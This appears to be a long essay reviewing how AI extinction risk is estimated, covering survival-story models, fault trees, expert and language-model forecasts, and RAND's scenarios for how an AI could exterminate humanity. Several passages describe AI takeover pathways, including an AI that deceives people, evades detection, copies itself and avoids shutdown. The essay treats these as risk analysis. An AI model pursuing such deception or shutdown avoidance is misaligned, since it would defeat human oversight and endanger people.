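The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist about each route, but their estimates of doom differ by a factor of more than 6,500. Cappelen and colleagues think every route faces serious difficulties, so they consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable. They put the risk at 5% or more. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance needs to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk below 5%, and 95% sure to keep it below 1%.

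Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect ordinary methods of control to work, might well be that sure. The model can't show that they are wrong, because it only combines opinions about each route into an opinion about the whole. It also counts humanity as destroyed whenever the four routes fail, although the paper allows for adding others. A fifth route with a 30% chance of working would reduce the 24% to 17%. The problem with long chains applies here too, since doom again requires several failures in a row. If alignment fails because AI is much harder to understand than we thought, oversight will probably fail for the same reason.

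The 5% isn't comparable with Carlsmith's estimate either, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as doom. The long period makes oversight look much less promising, since a 0.1% risk each year compounds to 63% over a thousand years.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She would also count a future in which AI took so many resources that people survived with terribly low well-being, which is easy to add to the model. Her other objection, about accumulative risk, affects the model's structure. A technical plateau would stop AI from becoming powerful enough to overthrow us, but existing AI could still weaken society until it collapsed, so one success would not guarantee survival. If the moderate optimist's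 50% chance of a technical plateau came with a one-in-ten chance of such a collapse, the total risk would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%.

### The argument that safety work could make failure worse

Cappelen and colleagues describe an uncomfortable conflict between two of their routes. In their story, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody dies, so nobody bans further development. In 2040 a more powerful system gets around the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, a ban might have followed and saved everyone else.

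Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, turn this into a general argument. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will soon fall and break a few bones, but with it she will climb higher and fall to her death, so you shouldn't give it to her.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present a puzzle in the form of an argument against AI safety work. The first premise is that a serious failure, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is sure to happen. The second is that the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. The third is that safety work raises the expected level of power at the first failure. The fourth is that we shouldn't do things we expect to make matters worse. It follows that we shouldn't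 do safety work. They consider this conclusion highly implausible, but find the argument surprisingly hard to escape.

An optimist would reject the first premise and say that safety may improve fast enough to prevent failure. The counterargument is that safety measures always depend on something fallible, such as a programmer or an off switch, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage is to cause. Even if safety were usually ahead, one short period when danger overtook it could be enough to cause a failure. Trying to limit the damage an AI failure can do runs into the same difficulties. If a late failure would be a hundred times as bad as an early one, safety measures that prevent the early failure are worth adopting only if they make it more than 99% likely that no failure ever happens.

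The weak point of the argument is its assumption that an early disaster prevents later, larger ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times worse. They reply that AI disasters may not be independent of each other as these attacks are, since a small one might lead people to prevent a larger one.

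So everything depends on how much an accident would teach. Suppose one would kill 20,000 people but also frighten governments into reducing the risk of extinction. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would save more lives than it cost if it reduced that risk by more than

20,000 / 8.3 billion ≈ 2.4 in a million.

That is a tiny amount, but preventing the accident could reduce the risk by as much if, in doing so, researchers learned something that also worked on stronger systems. Nobody has measured either effect. The argument is therefore a poor reason to give up safety work, though it does support publicising near misses so that people can learn from them.

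Vredenburgh adds two objections to relying on accidents. A regulator who kept the rules weak in the hope of a useful disaster would be using its victims as a mere means to help others. Risks may also accumulate without warning, just as banks can run down their cash reserves for years without trouble because they can borrow from one another. She recommends something like central banks' stress tests, in which officials check how well a system would withstand a sudden shock.

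### Hazard models and fault trees

Specialists in natural disasters usually divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of harm, such as an earthquake. Exposure is the number of people or things in its way, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them. A strong earthquake does little harm in an empty desert, and it does far less harm in a city of well-built houses than in a city of badly built ones.

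The same division works for AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that criminals use AI to cause a long blackout, that 40 million people depend on the grid, and that a blackout would kill one in 20,000 of them. The expected loss is

0.10 × 40 million × 1/20,000 = 200 deaths a year.

Halving any of the three figures halves the risk. A company can make its model less useful to criminals, engineers can divide the grid so that fewer people lose power at once, and hospitals can buy generators. People who emphasise resilience mostly want to reduce exposure and vulnerability, while people who want to restrict AI are trying to reduce the hazard.

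*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a slightly different sequence: hazard, event and consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls the capability a hazard rather than a harm because medical researchers could use it too.

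Engineers use fault trees to show how such events combine. They start with the disaster, called the top event, and work backwards to its causes. An AND gate means several causes must all occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. An event tree runs the other way, starting with a fault and following what happens as each safety system works or fails. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first to use both methods on a large scale.

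Take a terrorist who wants an AI model's help to make a pathogen. He needs the model's help AND a company that will sell him the DNA. He can get the help if the model's safeguards fail OR if he has a stolen copy without safeguards. If the chance of failed safeguards is 10%, of a stolen copy 5%, and of careless DNA screening 10%, the risk is

(1 − 0.90 × 0.95) × 0.10 ≈ 1.5%.

Mistaking the OR gate for an AND gate would give 0.05%, about a thirtieth of the correct figure. Carlsmith's six premises form a single AND gate, as do the four survival stories, and Soares objects that there should be more OR gates.

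### What still prevents quantitative models of AI risk

Fault trees suit reactors better than they suit AI. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but, as Carlsmith remarks, it isn't trying to avoid cleanup. A power-seeking AI, by contrast, would look for any route to failure that its designers had left out of the tree.

In 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what prevents reliable models of AI risk. They concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. Researchers don't agree on whether to use fault trees, event trees or something else, so two teams studying the same danger may produce results that are hard to compare.

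Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling such links properly takes a lot of work, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. More detail doesn't necessarily improve a model, since each extra input needs evidence that may not exist, and the result can look far more accurate than it is.

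Another problem is that a typical model describes one attack against a fixed set of defences, while in reality both sides adapt, sometimes within hours. Models also cover only some of the ways something could go wrong, so their results are lower bounds on the risk. These may still help a company choose between safeguards, but they can't show that a system is safe.

The hardest part is checking the answers. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, because none has happened, and waiting for some would defeat the purpose. Standard tests of AI models show whether a capability exists, but not how often people would use it or how much harm would result. Modellers therefore rely on expert judgement, and few people know enough about both AI and, say, virology. Some researchers have tried asking language models to play the experts,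 which costs little but relies on AI to judge the danger of AI.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures. Two models may produce different estimates of the expected damage but the same ranking of two safeguards, and that ranking may be enough to make a decision. Researchers can also test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers. These methods could make some of the smaller estimates in the company and state safety frameworks much less arbitrary, though they wouldn't validate Carlsmith's 5%.

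### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a problem that affects even a well-built model. Its result holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report usually gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times what the report claims.

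Mistakes of this size are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. They divide errors into bad theories, bad models and bad calculations. A preprint of *AI Survival Stories* contains a calculation error. It puts the chance of doom at roughly 24% to 81% for someone who gives each of four routes between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, but if each route has a 25% chance, the chance that all four fail is 0.75⁴, which is 32%, not 24%.

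Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists calculated that the yearly chance of it turning the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter was below two in a billion. Their argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. Five years after the collider started, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever have observed the Earth surviving. After correcting for this, they still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even bolder claim by a physicist, that the chance of a later collider causing a black-hole disaster was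 below 10⁻⁴⁰.

For AI, this matters most to people with extreme opinions. If there is a 5% chance that the strong optimist's estimate of 0.01% rests on a mistake, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall risk is about 0.26%, or 26 times as high. Huang's estimate of zero has the same problem, because an argument that something is impossible can be wrong. Yampolskiy's 99.99% does too. If there is a 5% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, humanity's chance of survival rises from 0.01% to about 4.5%.

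Carlsmith's 5% estimate would change much less. If the argument had a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were between 1% and 10%, the overall estimate would be between 4.2% and 6%.

Ord and colleagues expect some readers to object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that because nobody can describe how it would, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper, and conclude that even if there is a 90% chance their method is wrong, the report's estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

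The best protection against a flawed argument is a second argument that doesn't share its weaknesses. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Carlsmith's model and the survival stories provide much less of this protection. They divide the risk differently, but both rely on similar reasoning about why powerful AI would come into conflict with people, so one mistake in that reasoning could undermine both.

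## Whether the probability estimates can be trusted

Asking many people is one way to rely less on any single argument. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises them.

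The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth round of forecasts. In September 2026, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by language models. In November, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

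| Survey and date | Who answered | What AI would have to cause | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
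| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and AI experts | The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Medians 2.1% and 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | The same | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | Medians 0.38% and 3% |
| Expert panel, May to June 2026 | AI experts | The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Four language models | A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
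| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future | 2050 | No overall figure: three mathematicians said 60–80%, others said low, and some thought nobody knew enough to say |

### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts sets no deadline and counts permanent disempowerment, which needn't kill anyone, while the Institute's expert panel counts only deaths by 2100. The same person could therefore tell AI Impacts 10% and the Institute 2% without contradicting themselves.

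Hubinger's figure, by contrast, combines a very strict outcome (the death of all humans) with a very short deadline. If a 10% risk per decade continued at the same rate until 2100, it would grow to

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%.

Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times the panel's 5%, even though the panel would also count a disaster that killed only a tenth of humanity. Differences in wording can't explain the gap, so Hubinger and the median expert really do disagree.

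The severity of the outcome affects the estimate even more than the deadline does. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, compared with 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. A newspaper could accurately report either number as experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counts more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for each of 18 out of 24 risks.

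Small changes of wording also produce estimates that are hard to reconcile. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report a median answer of 10%, twice the median for the question about AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely to cause them than AI advances as a whole. Different researchers answered each version, but the pattern resembles Tversky and Kahneman's result about the invasion of Poland, in which people judged a more specific story to be more probable.

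The 2024 survey has an even larger anomaly. Portfolio reports that researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The researchers may still be right about extinction, but the 56-year gap suggests that many of them had no settled view of the future.

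Forecasters also make different assumptions about what governments will do. The panel's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A reader's comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that optimists may be expecting regulation. For example, a forecaster might be 90% sure that governments will restrict dangerous AI, and put the risk at 1% if they do and 20% if they don't. Her overall estimate is

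0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

A minister who took the 2.9% estimate as a reason not to regulate would raise the risk to 20%. This concern is realistic because the median panellist estimated a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Estimates can change when other people repeat them. Scribner writes that Amodei has estimated a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

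### What a median hides

The median in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few people change their answers. For example, if 52 of 100 researchers say 5% or less and 48 say 10% or more, the median doubles when three of them move from 5% to 10%. In the 2024 survey, 51% of the answers were 10% or higher, so the median was close to such a jump.

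Respondents also disagreed widely, which neither median shows. Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in the later survey said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts on the Institute's panel made up roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

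Someone using these answers in an expected-value calculation has to choose between the median and the mean. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, but a single eccentric answer can account for nearly all of it. The median limits the effect of eccentric answers, but it would still be 1% if the tenth expert were the only one who had understood the problem.

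### Who chooses to answer

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin questioned him on stage, and they surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Before the talk, these respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50%, ten times the figure from AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

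The audience was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. People who attend an event about superintelligence killing everyone are also unlikely to be typical. When Kestin and Soares asked them beforehand whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, 93% agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same words in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

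After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This is partly another effect of grouped answers, as the mean rose by only about six points. The people who knew least beforehand changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, too few to show a trend. The newcomers may have learned something important, or may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Either way, an estimate that one evening can shift by an average of 12 points is weak evidence about the world.

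Self-selection may affect the larger surveys too. AI Impacts sent almost 20,000 invitations in 2024, and about 10% of the recipients replied. If a fifth of all AI researchers were seriously worried, and 20% of them replied but only 7.5% of the rest did, the response rate would be 10% and 40% of respondents would be worried, twice the true share. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened. Grace and colleagues took steps to limit and measure bias in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts thought that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey because those companies now publish less, which might push the result either way.

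Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for wording that favours alarm. The surveys' lead author responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underrated the method because of misunderstandings.

Interviews with insiders are even less representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes videos of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the videos, found the speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The videos are good evidence that some well-informed people are sincerely afraid, but they can't show how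 common the fear is.

### The argument that no method supports the numbers

Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10–20%. According to Scribner, he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should take that admission seriously. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it in autumn 2026, saying the newer estimates were no more rigorous. The essay considers three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

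Induction estimates a probability from similar past cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, and the choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Human history shows how much the estimate can depend on which cases are chosen. Our own species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which suggests that the risk in any one century is tiny. But several other human species lived during that time and all of them died out, possibly because of us, so including them would raise the estimate.

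Deducing a probability requires a theory of how the event comes about. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact because asteroids move according to known laws. Nobody has such a theory of how AI and society will develop. Carlsmith's argument is deductive in form, with six premises, but the probability he assigns to each premise is still his own judgement.

These estimates are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something. We often have good reason to trust such judgements, because some forecasters have excellent records. But a good record is very weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 disasters and another gives each 0.01%, and none of the disasters happens. The probability of that result was 37% if the first forecaster was right and 99% if the second was. This favours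 the second by less than three to one, although their estimates differ a hundredfold. It would take about 460 such forecasts, again with no disasters, to favour the second by a hundred to one.

Forecasts of extinction are harder still to score, because nobody would be left to do it if they came true. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes how, before the first nuclear test in 1945, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. If it had destroyed the whole world, nobody could have collected on the bet.

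Narayanan and Kapoor question whether governments can legitimately base policy on unexplained forecasts. They think a government that forbids a company to release an open model owes the company and the public an explanation, and that a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% isn't an adequate one. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she also thinks that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more pessimistic groups, which is hard to justify if everybody is clueless.

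### Acting without a validated number

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to give a number still implies one. Take a $10 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. If a government values each of 330 million American lives at $7 million, as Shulman and Thornley do, and ignores discounting, the programme is worth its cost when the risk is above

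$10 billion / (0.1 × 330 million × $7 million) ≈ 1 in 23,000.

A government that rejects the programme as poor value is acting as if the risk were lower than that or the programme wouldn't work. Even if it refuses to discuss probabilities, it has to decide whether to spend the money.

This reply is right about the decision but doesn't justify the 10% estimate. The government only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below one in 23,000, and it could do that without choosing between 1% and 50%. It might also reject the measure for reasons unrelated to probability, such as a belief that it would violate people's rights.

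Governments act on unvalidated judgement in other areas too. In 2011 American intelligence officials gave President Obama estimates ranging from about 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. They had no formula for these estimates, but Obama ordered the raid. Deterrence policy has relied for decades on opinions about how likely nuclear war is. But intelligence analysts make many judgements that can later be checked, as the raid checked this one. Officials can use such cases to learn whose judgement to trust, whereas nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

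Both replies work best for cheap precautions. Another comment on Hanania's essay argues that policy should be much the same whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 17%: reduce it as far as possible. That seems right for research funding and safety tests. But under Bostrom's simplest formula, with the actual death rate, superintelligence should be launched once the risk falls below about 6%. Someone using that formula would launch immediately if they believed the risk was 2%, but would wait for years if they believed it was 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is most damaging to arguments like this, where a high-stakes choice depends on which of two guesses is correct.

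In a column for the Financial Times, the economist Tim Harford suggests that even an accurate forecast might not help. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Someone who knew that the risk from AI was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry about stolen weights, engineered viruses or a slow loss of political control. Harford wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures is a way to start serious conversations or to avoid them.

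### Two months of argument

If the disagreement came from ignorance of the other side's arguments, discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 and published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues. The institute recruited 11 experts in relevant subjects who were concerned about AI, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For about eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

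At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The higher estimate was still more than 160 times the lower one, and many participants said that something other than the discussions had changed their estimates.

One of the most promising questions was whether an independent group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer by 2030 would narrow the gap of about 20 points by only one point on average.

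Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the chance of some warning sign at 10% can't consistently raise his estimate above 1.2% when the sign appears, because

0.10 × 1.2% = 0.12%,

which already accounts for the whole of his original estimate. An event could move him to 20% only if he had thought it less than 0.6% likely. So a sceptic who expects some alarming incidents before 2030 has already allowed for them, and has no reason to be converted when they happen. His critics may see this as stubbornness, but it follows from his original forecast.

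The two groups agreed much more closely about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Many sceptics expected powerful AI to change the world slowly enough for people to adapt, at least during this century. This suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. However, it doesn't show that the sceptics expected the same disaster at a later date, because the thousand-year question also included population decline and widespread misery, which can fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

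### Checking the forecasts so far

By the middle of 2025, some of the short-term questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Institute published a comparison that September. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. Kestin and Soares write that this success also came more than a decade earlier than forecasters on the site Metaculus had predicted.

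The AI experts, who were the more worried group, forecast the olympiad result better than the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it unlikely. Their better forecast doesn't show that they are right about extinction. A forecast of extinction combines the chance that powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then kills everyone. A superforecaster might have reached 0.38% by giving superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 1.5% chance if it did. If recent progress convinced her that superintelligence was certain, her estimate would rise to 1.5%, half of the AI experts' 3%. The olympiad result gives her no reason to change her 1.5% chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives, because an AI system's ability to solve geometry problems is very weak evidence about whether it would turn on people or whether people could stop it.

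The check doesn't support the sceptics either. Nobody has died in an AI takeover since 2022, but people who expected a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 would have predicted that too. The Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their fear of extinction. So the results are a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that AI will progress slowly, but they give almost no evidence about the chance of disaster once AI has advanced.

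### Forecasts by language models

The Institute built AIRO partly because language models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring and can update their answers as the news changes. AIRO launched with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (Astra), and the median of 6% was three times the human experts' figure. The Institute defends the method by noting that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting ability. But ForecastBench uses questions whose answers people can check, so AIRO has the same problem as the superforecasters.

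Language models may also be repeating what people have written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave AI Impacts' general question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from human researchers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates. The models referred to polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks their estimates are unlikely to be independent judgements.

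More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. This could mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, but Kauk's data can't show this, because the models may have been trained on different texts. AIRO asks more precise questions than Kauk did, and its models can take recent events into account, so his result doesn't discredit it. But four models trained on much of the same writing provide far less evidence than four independent opinions would.

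AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms, including cyber incidents, epidemics and accidents caused by misaligned AI at several levels of severity, are more useful. Harford notes that people can observe such losses, which might reveal something about larger ones. If the models predicted the smaller incidents well for several years, we would have some reason to trust them about somewhat larger ones, but a catastrophe that killed 800 million people would still be far larger than anything they had been tested on.

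### Which premises separate the camps

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in the reasons people give for their views. They used language models to analyse the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. The models extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk and the premises behind each, including unstated ones. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers and identified the premises on which each pair conflicted.

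Koçak and colleagues separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. They also compared each kind of premise's share of the root disagreements with its share of everything the speakers said:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
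| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides mostly agreed about what AI can do now and whether extinction would be bad, but disagreed about what will happen and why. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Optimists answered that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near term, or that machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals.

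In the clearest comparison, Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to dangers that allow no second chance. Four other disagreements between them would disappear if they agreed on how fast AI will improve.

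The method has some weaknesses. Fridman chooses his guests, and most of the paired speakers never answered each other. A language model fills in unstated premises and might supply predictable ones that the speakers don't hold, although two human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. Values may also matter more than they appear to in the table, because podcast guests usually discuss whether a disaster will happen, not how many years of medical progress people should give up to make it less likely. Bostrom's surgery comparison and Jones's calculations show that people who agree about the risk can still disagree about how much progress to give up.

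Still, the adversarial collaboration gives some support to the main finding, because its participants had weeks to discover a hidden conflict of values and ended up disagreeing mainly about causes and forecasts. Evidence can reduce such disagreements, but some sooner than others. Each new generation of models provides evidence about how fast AI is improving. Evidence about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure is much harder to get, because every failure so far has been small enough to survive.

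## What it would take to get from catastrophe to extinction

Nobody has seen how people would cope with a catastrophic AI failure, but researchers can ask how one might kill everyone. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, did this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). They asked only whether an AI could exterminate humanity, not whether it would try. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

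RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. It defines extinction as the death of the whole species, which excludes the collapse of civilisation.

### RAND's three scenarios

The team thought nuclear war would not cause human extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

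Engineered pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that an attack might kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but said "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

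The third scenario is deliberately heating the atmosphere with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but enough of these gases might not. According to The Sociable, RAND's report calls this "a true extinction threat" and says it could falsify the team's hypothesis. The report also says it is unclear how AI would help bring this about. Somebody would have to make the gases on a very large scale without international monitors noticing.

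In all three cases, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI without all four would fail, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

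MIRI would dispute the first requirement, that an AI must have the objective of causing extinction, since an AI whose factories overheated the Earth would kill everyone without having that objective. RAND's conclusion about accidents holds for the three scenarios it studied, which didn't include an industrial build-up by an AI that no longer needed people.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

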